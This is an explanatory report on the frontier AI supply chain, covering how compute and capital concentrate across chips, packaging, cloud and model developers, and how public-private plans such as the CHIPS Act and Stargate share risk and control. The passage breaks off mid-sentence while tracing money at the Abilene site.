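# Public-private AI supply chain plans and the concentration of compute and capital in frontier AI

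## What the AI supply chain is and how governments join in it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. That work requires data, skilled researchers and compute, which is the processing capacity of specialised chips in data centres. Few companies come close to supplying all of this themselves. A typical developer rents data centres from one company, which buys chips from a second, which pays a third to manufacture them on machines that only a fourth company knows how to build. The AI supply chain is this sequence of inputs, from minerals and chipmaking tools through chips, electricity and data centres to the models.

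"Upstream" means nearer to the raw materials in the chain, and "downstream" means nearer to the final user. These terms simplify the chain into a line, but *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a network because one organisation often has several roles in it. A cloud company may supply a model developer, own part of it and compete with it. Money can also move in a circle, as when one company invests in a second, which invests in a third, which invests in the first. The paper's map includes about 9,700 organisations and draws on more than 13,000 public documents, but it has gaps where deals are private.

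Public bodies are also part of this network, as funders, regulators and customers. In a public-private plan, governments and companies share the funding, risk, ownership or direction of investment in the chain. Knowing what each step contributes and who controls it helps show what such a plan can change.

### From minerals to models

The chain starts with minerals, and refining matters more than mining. Chips need silicon, which smelters make from common quartz, and some chips also need small amounts of metals such as gallium. Akimitsu (2026) reports in *Artificial Intelligence* that China produces about 99 percent of the world's primary low-purity gallium. Gallium occurs in trace amounts in aluminium ore, and alumina refineries elsewhere could recover it, but producers in Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped producing it when cheaper Chinese gallium became available.

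The next stage is design. The American company Nvidia leads in designing the graphics processing units (GPUs) that do most AI work. It made its first GPUs for video games, and they turned out to suit AI because they carry out many calculations at once. Nvidia owns the designs, and other companies manufacture the chips. Gambacorta and Shreeti, in *Unpacking the AI supply chain*, attribute Nvidia's lead to an early start and to CUDA, the software through which programmers use its chips. Customers who switch to another supplier also have to change software.

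Manufacturing a chip takes a lithography machine, which prints the circuit pattern onto silicon. The Dutch firm ASML is the only company that sells machines using extreme ultraviolet light, and the newest chips need them. The machines stand in fabrication plants, or fabs. The leading operator is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which held about 90 percent of contract manufacturing for the most advanced chips in the 2024 estimates that appear in the OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure*. (The OECD, or Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, is a body of mostly wealthy countries.)

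The logic die that a fab produces needs high-bandwidth memory beside it to feed it data quickly. The South Korean firm SK Hynix leads in making this memory. Advanced packaging then joins the die and memory into one unit, a step that TSMC also dominates. In 2025, packaging held back the whole industry. According to Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints*, the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90 percent of the world's supply of both high-bandwidth memory and TSMC's main type of advanced packaging, but only about 12 percent of advanced logic dies, so more logic dies would not have produced many more AI chips.

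Finished chips go into data centres, which supply networking, cooling and electricity. The largest owners are the hyperscalers, companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google that rent out computing from very large data centres. The obstacle with electricity is the time it takes to connect new supply, rather than reliance on a single supplier like ASML. According to Akimitsu's figures, a new power plant in the United States typically waits about five years for a grid connection.

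Cloud services let customers rent chips in data centres by the hour. Amazon Web Services had the largest share in the national cloud markets that competition authorities have studied. At the downstream end, developers such as OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, use the rented compute to train models and run them for users. Some firms span several steps. Google, for example, designs AI chips, runs data centres, rents out capacity in them and uses them to train its own models.

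### Why the money goes in first

Training is a very long series of small corrections to a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Each round of calculation is divided among many chips, which must combine their results before the next round can begin. Large models therefore need thousands of GPUs working in parallel and exchanging data continuously, as the OECD explains.

Suppose a training run uses 10,000 chips for three months. One chip would need 2,500 years to do the same work, even if it had enough memory to hold the model. Using 10,000 chips in 10,000 different offices would not work either, because slow connections would leave them idle most of the time. The developer must secure the cluster, its network and its power supply before the run starts.

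Most of the money must therefore be spent before the model brings in any revenue. An advanced fab takes years to build and is profitable only at very large scale. Epoch AI estimates that the logic die in an AI chip is made roughly 16 weeks before the chip ships and packaged about eight weeks before. New transmission lines can take four to eight years. Electricity is a data centre's largest operating expense, but the hardware costs far more over the life of the facility. The hardware also becomes outdated quickly, because Nvidia now releases a new generation every year.

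An investor in this position looks for somebody to share the risk. Sometimes that is another company. Nvidia, for example, has agreed to buy, through to 2032, any computing capacity that CoreWeave, an AI cloud firm, fails to sell. A government can make the same promise, and it can also share the risk in ways that no company can.

### What a government can offer or withhold

| Instrument | What it changes for the firm |
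|---|---|
| Grant | The firm receives cash that it does not repay, so the project costs it less. |
| Tax credit | The firm's tax bill falls in proportion to what it invests, and the firm largely chooses the investment. |
| Loan | The firm gets cash that it must repay, usually on easier terms than a bank would offer. |
| Loan guarantee | The firm can borrow privately at a lower rate, because the government promises to repay the lenders if the firm cannot. |
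| Purchase commitment | The firm knows before it builds that it will have a buyer, or a minimum price. |
| Equity stake | The firm gets money without debt and gives up part of its ownership, with or without votes. |
| Export licence | The firm can reach certain foreign customers only if the government agrees. |
| Land and permits | The firm can build sooner, or on a site otherwise closed to it. |
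| Direct ownership | The government owns the facility itself, and private firms become its contractors, users or competitors. |

The OECD's *Government support in industrial sectors* (2023) sorts support by how value reaches the firm. The state may give cash, forgo tax or take on risk. Risk is the easiest to overlook, since a guarantee may cost the treasury nothing when it is signed and the whole loan years later. Angeles (2026) examined 1,783 loan programmes and 596 guarantee programmes and finds the same economic logic in both, in that the government bears the risk whether it lends the money itself or guarantees a bank's loan.

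To subsidise industry, China relies heavily on cheap loans from state-linked lenders, Europe favours grants, and Japan, South Korea and the United States lean towards tax concessions, according to the OECD's *Industrial subsidies hit USD 108 billion and reshape global competition* (2026). In the OECD data for 2005 to 2024, cheap lending tends to grow in a crisis, perhaps because governments can arrange it faster than a grant or a tax change.

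Most large programmes combine instruments. The US CHIPS Act of 2022 offers chipmakers grants, loans and guarantees alongside a tax credit, which Congress later raised from 25 to 35 percent of qualifying capital spending. Congress also exempted some of the projects from environmental review. The choice of instrument affects who has control, as the case of the chipmaker Intel in the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026) illustrates. The Commerce Department normally pays grants in stages, as the company completes agreed milestones. In August 2025 the government instead agreed to take 9.9 percent of Intel in return for its award money. Intel could collect much of the money promptly and no longer had to meet the milestones for its commercial fabs. Taxpayers now share in Intel's gains and losses, but the government gave up one way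 of influencing what Intel builds. It gained a different kind of influence through the right to buy a further 5 percent if Intel gives up majority ownership of its manufacturing business.

Anyone who builds a gallium or rare-earth refinery outside China must expect established producers to cut their prices until the newcomer fails, and lenders expect this too. Akimitsu argues that a purchase commitment, in the form of a guaranteed buyer or a price floor, lets such a refinery get financing because a price war can no longer ruin it.

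Besides funding the supply chain, governments can require licences for exports. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China. The CHIPS Act also bars the firms it funds from expanding chipmaking in countries the United States considers security threats for ten years, with limited exceptions, according to the OECD's *The US CHIPS and Science Act*. China began requiring export licences for gallium in 2023 and banned its sale to the United States in 2024.

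Why would anyone fear losing a metal that makes up a negligible part of a chip's cost? Akimitsu answers with a standard result. Let θ be an input's share of the cost of a product. A 1 percent rise in the input's price then raises the product's cost by about θ percent:

∂ ln C / ∂ ln p = θ

Here C is the unit cost of the product and p is the price of the input. If gallium made up a thousandth of a chip's cost, doubling its price would raise that cost by about 0.1 percent. But a manufacturer that cannot get gallium at any price cannot make chips that need it. A chokepoint is a step in the supply chain with so few suppliers that one of them can cut off everyone downstream. The danger there is mostly losing the supply rather than paying more for it.

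### Concentration, market power and political power

People arguing about AI often conflate concentration, market power and political power. Concentration means that a market has few suppliers. The usual measure, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, adds up the squares of the suppliers' percentage market shares. Market power is the ability to set terms, for instance by charging well above cost or refusing a customer who has no other supplier. Political power is influence over public decisions such as subsidies, export rules and permits.

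The market for ordinary computer memory, known as DRAM, is concentrated, but its suppliers often have little power over prices. Three companies, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, make most of the world's memory chips. DRAM designs follow industry standards, so one maker's chips are a fair substitute for another's, and the OECD describes the product as commodity-like, with highly cyclical prices. When the three have built too many factories, they struggle to keep prices up, though in a shortage they can charge a great deal. The same companies also make high-bandwidth memory, where their position is stronger because customers such as Nvidia have ordered custom versions. Since both markets have the same number of suppliers, that number is a poor guide to the terms a buyer can get.

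Political power also depends less on market power than it seems. The economist Luigi Zingales, whose work Akimitsu draws on, argues that the two reinforce each other, because a dominant firm has both the money to seek political favour and a position worth protecting. That seems plausible for dominant firms, but it does not explain Intel, which has lost ground in advanced manufacturing and still secured a deal that would make the US government its largest shareholder. It is hard to tell from the deal's terms whether it reflects Intel's influence over Washington or Washington's over Intel.

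### How to tell a shift from entrenchment

A plan entrenches the leading firms if it makes those who already control a layer harder to challenge than they would have been without it. It shifts power if control, access or income moves to somebody else. Both definitions compare the plan with no plan, and four questions make the comparison concrete:

1. Who owns the assets?
2. Who gets access to them, and on what terms?
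3. Who decides what to build and whom to serve?
4. Who bears the losses and who receives the gains?

A claim that power will shift is incomplete unless it includes who would gain that power. It could be rival firms, a government, other countries or the public, and people who welcome one of these shifts may dread another. When a state takes voting shares in a chipmaker, the state gains power, but competitors and citizens may not. Public compute, meaning computing capacity that a government owns or funds and allocates by public rules, can widen access for university researchers without changing any commercial market.

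Location is easy to confuse with control. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the chain into 137 elements and records where suppliers have their headquarters and where production takes place. Swiss companies supply nine of the elements, but only one of the nine is produced in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies supply one element, while four are produced in Vietnam. Liu and Turobov caution that neither kind of link establishes that a government controls anything. For example, TSMC's subsidised fabs in Arizona move production towards the United States, but TSMC still owns them, so the plan strengthens the firm that already led.

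A single plan can also reduce concentration at one layer of the supply chain while increasing it at another. For example, a government might guarantee a loan to a competitor of TSMC for an advanced packaging plant, which would shift control over packaging away from TSMC. But the lenders might insist on a committed customer, and Nvidia might reserve the plant's whole output for ten years. Smaller chip designers would then be no better off, and Nvidia would strengthen its lead in chip design by gaining a supplier they could not use.

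Answering the fourth question requires tracing the money past its first recipient. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) models a subsidy that reimburses businesses for each unit of AI they use. The developer can respond by changing its licence fee and how far customers can adapt its AI model, so it may capture part of the benefit that the government meant for those customers.

The hardest part of the test is working out what would have happened without the plan, which nobody can observe. The date a company announces a project is weak evidence, because companies also act on subsidies they expect. Samsung announced its new fab in Texas in November 2021, nine months before the CHIPS Act became law, but it may have been counting on the money already. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2026 working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research which found that US semiconductor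 firms had started hiring in expectation of federal money as early as June 2021, when the Senate passed an earlier bill.

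## How concentrated compute and capital have become

Spending is the easiest part of this concentration to measure, because the largest buyers publish accounts every quarter. Between July and September 2026, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $210 billion on capital expenditure (long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment). *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that this was 84 percent more than a year earlier and equal to 84 percent of what the four spent in all of 2024, which implies a 2024 total of about $250 billion. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the hyperscalers raised their spending by about 70 percent in 2025, which would bring that year's total to somewhat more than $400 billion. For 2026, the companies forecast a combined total of $720 billion to $740 billion.

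| Company | 2026 forecast, as of January | 2026 forecast, as of October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Total | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

Some of this money has little to do with AI, since Amazon, for example, also builds warehouses. Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion between July and October, which Fitzgerald attributes to outside suppliers delivering capacity late. The four companies had spent over $515 billion by the end of September, so their forecasts leave at most about $225 billion for the last quarter, close to what they spent in the third.

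The companies used to pay for nearly all of this out of their own cash, but that is changing. Asianet Newsable's *Big Tech Capex Scorecard* reports that Amazon burned through $7.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, after generating $14.8 billion in the same quarter of 2025. Amazon still expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027. The Italian outlet LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports that the four companies and Oracle, another large cloud firm, issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026. Hardly any other private company could borrow on this scale. The article also cites a Bank of America estimate of hyperscaler spending in 2027, the top of which is $1,163 billion.

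### What it costs to train and to compete

The cost of training has grown faster than the spending on data centres. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, start from an estimate of $480 million for training Grok-4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI. That covers hardware and electricity but leaves out salaries. The cost of the largest training runs rose about 2.4 times a year between 2016 and 2024, and if it kept doing so, a leading run in 2028 would cost

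$480 million × 2.4³ ≈ $6.6 billion

The same memo projects that the cost of the leading compute cluster will grow by a factor of 1.9 each year, from $3 billion in 2025 to about $20.6 billion in 2028.

Projections like these are sensitive to their starting figures. The memo's growth rate for clusters comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which projects that the leading machine of 2030 will cost $200 billion, contain two million chips and need 9 gigawatts of power. Extending the memo's trend to 2030 gives about $74 billion. The growth rate is the same, so the gap must come from the starting figure. Industry leaders have also expected faster growth. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, predicted training runs of $5–10 billion by 2026, while the memo's trend gives $1.15 billion for that year.

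A single training run is also only a small part of what a developer pays for. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In 2025, about half of OpenAI's compute went to serving users and half to research and training. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that most of OpenAI's research and training compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to the final runs that produced finished models. A newcomer who could raise $480 million for one run would therefore still be far from matching the leaders.

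Funding for developers is also concentrated by country. According to Nextgov's *Trump policies are helping ensure the US leads in global AI revolution* (2026), White House economic advisers count $109 billion of private AI investment in the United States in 2024 and $9 billion in China. They also credit the United States with about 75 percent of reported venture funding for generative AI startups. The Chinese figure is misleading by itself because much of China's AI funding comes from the state. *The State of AI Competition in Advanced Economies* (Haag, 2025), a note for the US Federal Reserve, cites research which found that Chinese local government funds put roughly $184 billion into nearly 10,000 AI-related firms over a decade.

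The money is concentrated in a few companies, which totals by country do not show. OpenAI, for example, plans to spend more on compute in 2026 alone than all American generative AI startups received in venture investment from 2012 to 2024, which Haag's data put at about $36 billion.

### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent at the start of 2024. Epoch measures compute in H100-equivalents, converting each chip into a number of Nvidia H100 GPUs by comparing peak calculations per second. This measure does not account for how well a chip performs on a particular job.

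Google owns the most AI compute, equivalent to about 5 million H100s or roughly a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Almost 4 million of those come from TPUs, which Google designs for itself. Microsoft follows with just under 3.5 million, then Amazon with roughly 2.5 million, Meta with about 2.25 million and Oracle with just over 1 million.

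States used to hold a much larger share of computing capacity. In a separate dataset of large clusters, Epoch AI finds that the private share rose from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025. Public clusters grew by a factor of 1.8 a year, while private clusters grew by a factor of 2.7.

Owning chips and using them are different things in this industry. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* credits rented compute to the cloud company and not to the tenant, so OpenAI and Anthropic hardly appear in its data. Both rent nearly everything they use. A count of users gives this picture for the end of 2025:

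| Developer | Compute in use (H100-equivalents, median estimate) | 90 percent range | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10% |

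The shares come from dividing the medians, and the ranges are wide enough that Google DeepMind may well have been ahead of OpenAI. DeepMind and Meta's laboratory are the hardest to estimate because their parent companies publish little about how they divide their chips among research, advertising, search and, in Google's case, cloud customers.

These five developers probably used less than half of the world's compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest runs smaller language models, image and video generators, and the systems that choose what people see on Instagram. But OpenAI and Anthropic are gaining share. Epoch AI puts their combined share at 15 to 20 percent of working compute, and calculates that two developers with 20 percent would reach 40 percent in two and a half years if their compute quadrupled each year while the world's tripled.

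### Shares by country

Abecassis and colleagues state that the United States "controls approximately 75% of global AI compute capacity", China 15 percent and the EU 5 percent. They cite an Epoch AI page that gives the United States about three-quarters and China 15 percent as of May 2025. Haag, using Epoch AI data up to July 2025, arrives at 74, 14 and 4.8 percent. Abecassis and colleagues therefore report their source correctly except for the word "controls", because the data show where clusters are located, not who controls them. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI Supercomputers* points out that people can use a cluster remotely from anywhere.

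The sample is also small. Pilz, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *GPU Clusters*, estimate that their dataset covers 10 to 20 percent of the world's total, though they think it is broadly representative. A chart in the *Blueprint* shows how much is missing. It gives the United States 1,079,000 H100-equivalents in October 2025, when chipmakers had sold close to 20 million worldwide.

The ownership data cover far more chips, and they support the American figure. Five American companies own 71 percent, not counting SpaceXAI or smaller cloud firms such as CoreWeave. The figures for China differ greatly. In the ownership data, Chinese companies held just over 5 percent of the world's compute at the end of 2025, less than any one of the four largest hyperscalers, and their share had been falling.

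Several things could explain the gap between 5 and 15 percent. The ownership figure excludes chips smuggled into China despite American export controls, as well as compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports trade data consistent with more than $3 billion of chips smuggled through Malaysia, but Epoch AI doubts that smuggling reaches the millions of chips needed to close much of the gap. The unit also matters. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* measures the same ownership data in gigawatts of power and gets about 11 percent for China. If both numbers are right, Chinese-owned chips do less than half as much calculation per watt as chips owned elsewhere. The 5 percent figure is the better guide for comparing what companies can train.

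Haag warns that all such indicators for China are unreliable and that capacity may not be in use. Chinese media reported in March 2025 that up to 80 percent of the country's newly built computing resources were idle.

The EU's 5 percent probably overstates European control, since it refers to machines on European soil and American hyperscalers often build abroad.

### The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, layer by layer

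Percentages for the top three or top five firms are hard to compare across markets, because they depend on where one stops counting. The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) avoids this by using every firm's share. Suppose four firms have 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of a market. The index is

40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000

If the two smallest firms merge, the shares become 40, 30 and 30, and the index rises to 3,400. The increase is always twice the product of the merging firms' shares, here 2 × 20 × 10 = 400. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so a market with one very large firm and many small ones scores higher than a market of equally sized firms.

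Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. That number is 3.3 for the four-firm market and 2.9 after the merger. American competition authorities have treated markets scoring above 1,800 as highly concentrated since 2023. The threshold in their 2010 guidelines was 2,500.

Akimitsu calculates or collects the index for most steps of the AI supply chain as of July 2026:

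| Layer | Largest share | HHI | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model usage | 19% (one provider) | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 63% (three firms together) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip design software | 74% (three firms together) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (one firm) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Leading-edge lithography | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 | 1.0 |

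Akimitsu concludes that the public debate about AI monopolies focuses on the wrong end of the supply chain. Models and cloud services get most of regulators' attention but score below the threshold of 1,800. The earlier steps in the chain score up to five times that threshold, and competition authorities can do little about most of them because the suppliers are abroad.

The upstream figures are solid in that nobody disputes who makes the machines or who packages the chips. They are slightly low by design, because where a source lumps small suppliers together, Akimitsu leaves out their squared shares. A 90 percent share for TSMC therefore gives exactly 8,100.

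The paper gives no concentration index for AI chips, but it puts the leading supplier's share at 86 percent. Squaring that share alone gives about 7,400. The 86 percent figure may overstate the supplier's share of computing capacity, because Google's TPUs make up about a fifth of the world's compute, so no other company's chips can account for much more than 80 percent. One possible reason for the difference is that sales figures miss chips like TPUs, which the OECD notes have typically been available only through their designer's own cloud service.

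For the cloud layer, Akimitsu acknowledges using revenue as a proxy for capacity. As a rough check, Epoch AI's ownership shares of about 25, 17, 12, 11 and 5 percent for the five hyperscalers give an index of around 1,200, excluding all other owners. This is close enough to 1,410 to suggest that the choice of measure matters little here. The index is well below the threshold even though the five companies own 71 percent of capacity.

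The gradient from low to high is weaker at the mineral end, where the indices measure concentration by country rather than by firm. Gallium production scores 9,804, graphite processing 8,649 and rare-earth processing 8,100. Akimitsu attributes this concentration to a lack of refineries elsewhere, not to geology. China contains many separate companies, so an index of firms would be lower. The country figures are still informative, because a country can act as one supplier when it restricts exports. However, they should be compared with other country figures, and the model layer also scores high when measured by country.

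### Why models look competitive by firm and concentrated by country

Akimitsu gives two further indices for the model layer, both based on counts of the frontier models that organisations release. The index by developer was about 490 in 2025. The index by developers' nationality rose from about 2,977 in 2023 to about 5,539 in 2026.

These results are compatible because the index squares each share. With ten developers that each account for 10 percent of releases, the index by developer is 10 × 10² = 1,000. If they come from ten different countries, the index by country is also 1,000. If five are American and five Chinese, each country has 50 percent and the index by country is 50² + 50² = 5,000, even though no developer has merged with another or gained share. Something similar has happened among real developers, as organisations in the United States and China have come to account for nearly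 all releases.

The size of the rise is less certain. The 2026 value is based on only 23 models released up to July, against 164 in the whole of 2025, and Akimitsu labels it provisional. A single release moves a country's 2026 share by more than four percentage points. The index for 2025, the last full year, is a better guide and can be calculated from Akimitsu's counts. Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 models and American ones 68, so their squared shares add up to about 4,040. The remaining 17 models could add at most slightly more than 100. The index by country therefore rose by about a third between 2023 and 2025, and the later jump past 5,500 may shrink or disappear once the 2026 data are complete.

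Counting releases also gives a small experimental model the same weight as one with hundreds of millions of users, which is a good reason to prefer a measure of usage, if a representative one exists.

### How far the usage figure can bear weight

The usage index of 1,150 comes from OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers send requests to many different models through one connection. Developers who sign up want to switch between models, so they are likely to spread their usage around. The data exclude people who use ChatGPT directly, and OpenAI serves around a billion users.

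The national shares on OpenRouter also look unusual. Chinese open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, drew about 66 percent of the platform's activity in July 2026, while Chinese companies own about 5 percent of the world's compute. The two figures are compatible, since an American cloud firm can run a Chinese model, but it would be surprising if two-thirds of the world's AI usage went to Chinese models. Akimitsu acknowledges that the OpenRouter figure is a snapshot of one platform.

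The index would probably be much higher if it were based on revenue. Revenue is hard to divide fully among developers because Google and Meta earn a good deal of their AI income through search and advertising, but Anthropic's figures provide some evidence. Its annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and reportedly approached $45 billion by May. OpenRouter's leading provider has a 19 percent share. For $45 billion to be only 19 percent of the market, all developers together would have to earn about $237 billion a year. Amazon's entire cloud business took in $46 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $184 billion at an annual rate. It is hard to believe that model developers were earning more than that in May.

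A firm with 42.4 percent of a market contributes 1,800 points by itself, enough to reach the American threshold for a highly concentrated market. Anthropic's share alone would have put the model layer in that range in May if all developers together were earning less than about $106 billion a year.

Compute provides a third measure of concentration. If the five developers in Epoch AI's table were the whole market, their shares would give a concentration index of about 2,200. As shares of all the world's working compute, the same five firms contribute only about 300 to the index. The true figure for frontier AI is closer to 2,200, because most of the remaining compute is used for other work. But 2,200 is too high, because it leaves out every Chinese developer and all the smaller ones.

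The claim that the model layer is unconcentrated depends on data from an unrepresentative platform. Akimitsu's broader finding still holds, because even a concentration index of 2,200 or 3,000 for models would be far below those for packaging and lithography.

### Ties that market shares miss

In frontier AI, firms are often not independent of one another or of firms in neighbouring markets, though every index so far treats them as if they were. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, observes that several competing models may depend on the same cloud provider or chip supplier, so customers who think they are spreading their risk still rely on one company.

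Investments by cloud companies in developers are the best-known of these ties. The US Federal Trade Commission studied such partnerships in a 2025 report, looking at how they affect access to inputs such as computing power. Amazon's stake in Anthropic, on which it has spent $8 billion, is a good case to trace because the money can come back:

1. Amazon pays for shares, and Anthropic receives cash.
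2. Anthropic needs compute, and rents much of it from Amazon. At the end of 2025 one Amazon campus in Indiana, Project Rainier, held about 500,000 H100-equivalents of Amazon's own Trainium chips for Anthropic.
3. Anthropic's rent appears in Amazon's accounts as cloud sales.
4. Strong cloud sales help Amazon justify building more data centres, and Anthropic's growth raises the value of the shares.

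Anthropic also has income from customers and other investors, so nobody can trace a particular dollar around this loop. Still, someone looking only at Amazon's sales would see demand that Amazon had partly paid for. If Anthropic ran into trouble, Amazon would lose a large customer and the value of its investment at the same time.

The loop's importance depends on its size relative to Anthropic's total spending on compute. Anthropic reportedly spent about $3 billion on compute across all its suppliers in the first quarter of 2026 and expected to spend $6 billion in the second. At the later rate, Amazon's entire $8 billion investment would cover four months. Customers must by now be paying for most of Anthropic's compute, either directly or because their demand makes investors willing to pay for it. Amazon's investment probably mattered more earlier, when it helped determine which cloud and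 chips Anthropic would build its systems around.

Chip companies also support their customers. Nvidia has promised to buy any capacity CoreWeave can't sell, which makes it safer for CoreWeave to borrow and to order more Nvidia chips. If demand falls, Nvidia will pay to use chips it had already counted as sold. The OECD lists other links between layers of the supply chain. Nvidia has invested in Intel, which has tried to design a rival to Nvidia's GPUs and will now make processors for Nvidia's AI systems. ASML, near the upstream end of the chain, owns part of the French model developer Mistral.

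The HHI also measures concentration only among sellers. Nvidia dominates its market, but four or five customers provided about half of its data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. Buyers of that size have bargaining power that a university or a startup lacks, and several of them are designing chips to replace Nvidia's.

Long-term capacity contracts tie rivals to each other more directly. In April 2026 Anthropic agreed to expand its contracts with Amazon and Google by several gigawatts and added CoreWeave as a supplier. OpenAI signed with Google in 2025 and with Amazon in February 2026. Meta has rented from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave since late 2025. Google therefore supplies compute to three of the four developers that compete most closely with its own laboratory. These agreements take capacity off the market before anyone else can bid for it. Epoch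 AI considers Anthropic and OpenAI the most likely cause of a roughly 30 percent rise in hourly GPU prices in the first months of 2026.

In the most unusual of the contracts, Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent all of the Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 from xAI, a direct competitor, for up to $15 billion a year. The contract does not change who owns the compute, so it does not affect an index of ownership. But shifting 300,000 units from SpaceXAI to Anthropic in the table of users, with everything else unchanged, raises the index for the five developers by about 140 points, as much as a merger between two firms with shares of 10 and 7 percent.

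## The large public-private plans and their terms

Contracts such as Anthropic's with Amazon don't require a government, but since 2024 governments and companies have also announced joint plans for the AI supply chain, with headline sums from $250 million to several trillion dollars. These sums are hard to compare because some are only announced, while others are committed or spent. An announced sum is what a plan's sponsors say they want to raise or spend, a committed sum has a signed loan, contract or award behind it, and a spent sum has been paid.

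### Sam Altman's plan for chip plants

In February 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was seeking investors for an expansion of chipmaking. One of its sources said the plan could cost $5 trillion to $7 trillion. The upper figure is about thirteen times worldwide chip sales in 2023, which were about $527 billion.

As the Journal described the idea, investors would finance dozens of new fabs and the power to run them, established chipmakers such as TSMC would operate the fabs, and OpenAI would promise to buy much of the output. Altman had talked to Masayoshi Son, head of the Japanese investment group SoftBank, and to Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). He had also met the US commerce secretary.

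On Lex Fridman's podcast in March 2024, Altman said he had never claimed to be raising $7 trillion and called the figure misinformation. He did not deny the talks, and in the same interview he predicted that the world would want an enormous amount of compute. The figure is best read as one source's guess at what everyone involved might spend over many years.

No such network of fabs was built. The New York Times reported that by September 2024 Altman had scaled the idea down to hundreds of billions of dollars and planned to start with data centres in the United States. Son and Abu Dhabi stayed interested and were partners in Stargate four months later.

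### Stargate

President Trump announced Stargate at the White House on 21 January 2025, his first full day in office, with Altman, Son and Larry Ellison of Oracle beside him. The joint venture would spend $100 billion at first, and as much as $500 billion by 2029, on AI data centres in the United States. The full sum averages $125 billion a year over four years, well below the $220 billion that Amazon alone expects to spend in 2026.

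The Information reported that OpenAI and SoftBank would each put in $19 billion and hold 40 percent, and that Oracle and MGX, an investment firm owned by the Abu Dhabi government, would each put in $7 billion. The owners' pledges total $52 billion, about a tenth of the headline figure. Lenders and outside investors would have to supply the rest.

Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with OpenAI, said at once that the partners did not have the money, which Altman denied. Later reports gave Musk's claim some support. SoftBank expected to borrow its first $10 billion from the Japanese bank Mizuho and other lenders, and the Wall Street Journal reported that SoftBank might put up only about 10 percent as equity and borrow the rest.

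Son chairs the venture. According to Altman, SoftBank is responsible for its finances and OpenAI for its operations. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI alone would use the capacity. The US government is not an owner, and Trump presented the project as private investment.

Governments still contributed a good deal. Trump promised emergency declarations and executive orders to speed construction, especially of the power supply. Stargate's target of 10 gigawatts for $500 billion works out to $50 billion per gigawatt. If the owners borrowed all of that at 8 percent, a finished one-gigawatt site that waited a year for electricity would cost them $4 billion in interest while earning nothing. Careful owners would lose less because they would delay buying the chips, but government action that shortened the wait by a year would still be worth billions to them, and that benefit would not appear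 in any budget.

Public lending also pays for part of the grid. Patteson (2026), in *Trump finalizes $3 billion loan to upgrade Texas grid*, reports a federal loan of $3.26 billion for roughly 100 transmission projects across Texas. The administration justified the loan by citing demand from data centres. Stargate has several sites in Texas, but the loan is for the state's grid as a whole, so the $3.26 billion should not be counted as a subsidy to Stargate.

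Some of the "private" capital comes from a state. MGX's reported $7 billion is Abu Dhabi's money, and Abu Dhabi gets shares for it. The US government helps with permits and power lines, but American taxpayers get no shares. The UAE is also linked to the project through Stargate UAE, a data centre that the Abu Dhabi company G42 announced in May 2025 with OpenAI, Oracle, SoftBank, Nvidia and Cisco. That site can receive American chips only if the US government approves their export.

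What has Stargate built? The evidence from 2025 looks contradictory. In July OpenAI wrote that it had begun early training work at the first site, in Abilene, Texas. In August Bloomberg reported that the project had not started and had raised none of its $500 billion. Both can be true, because "Stargate" is the name of a joint venture and also OpenAI's label for a wider building programme. At Abilene the money moves through several companies:

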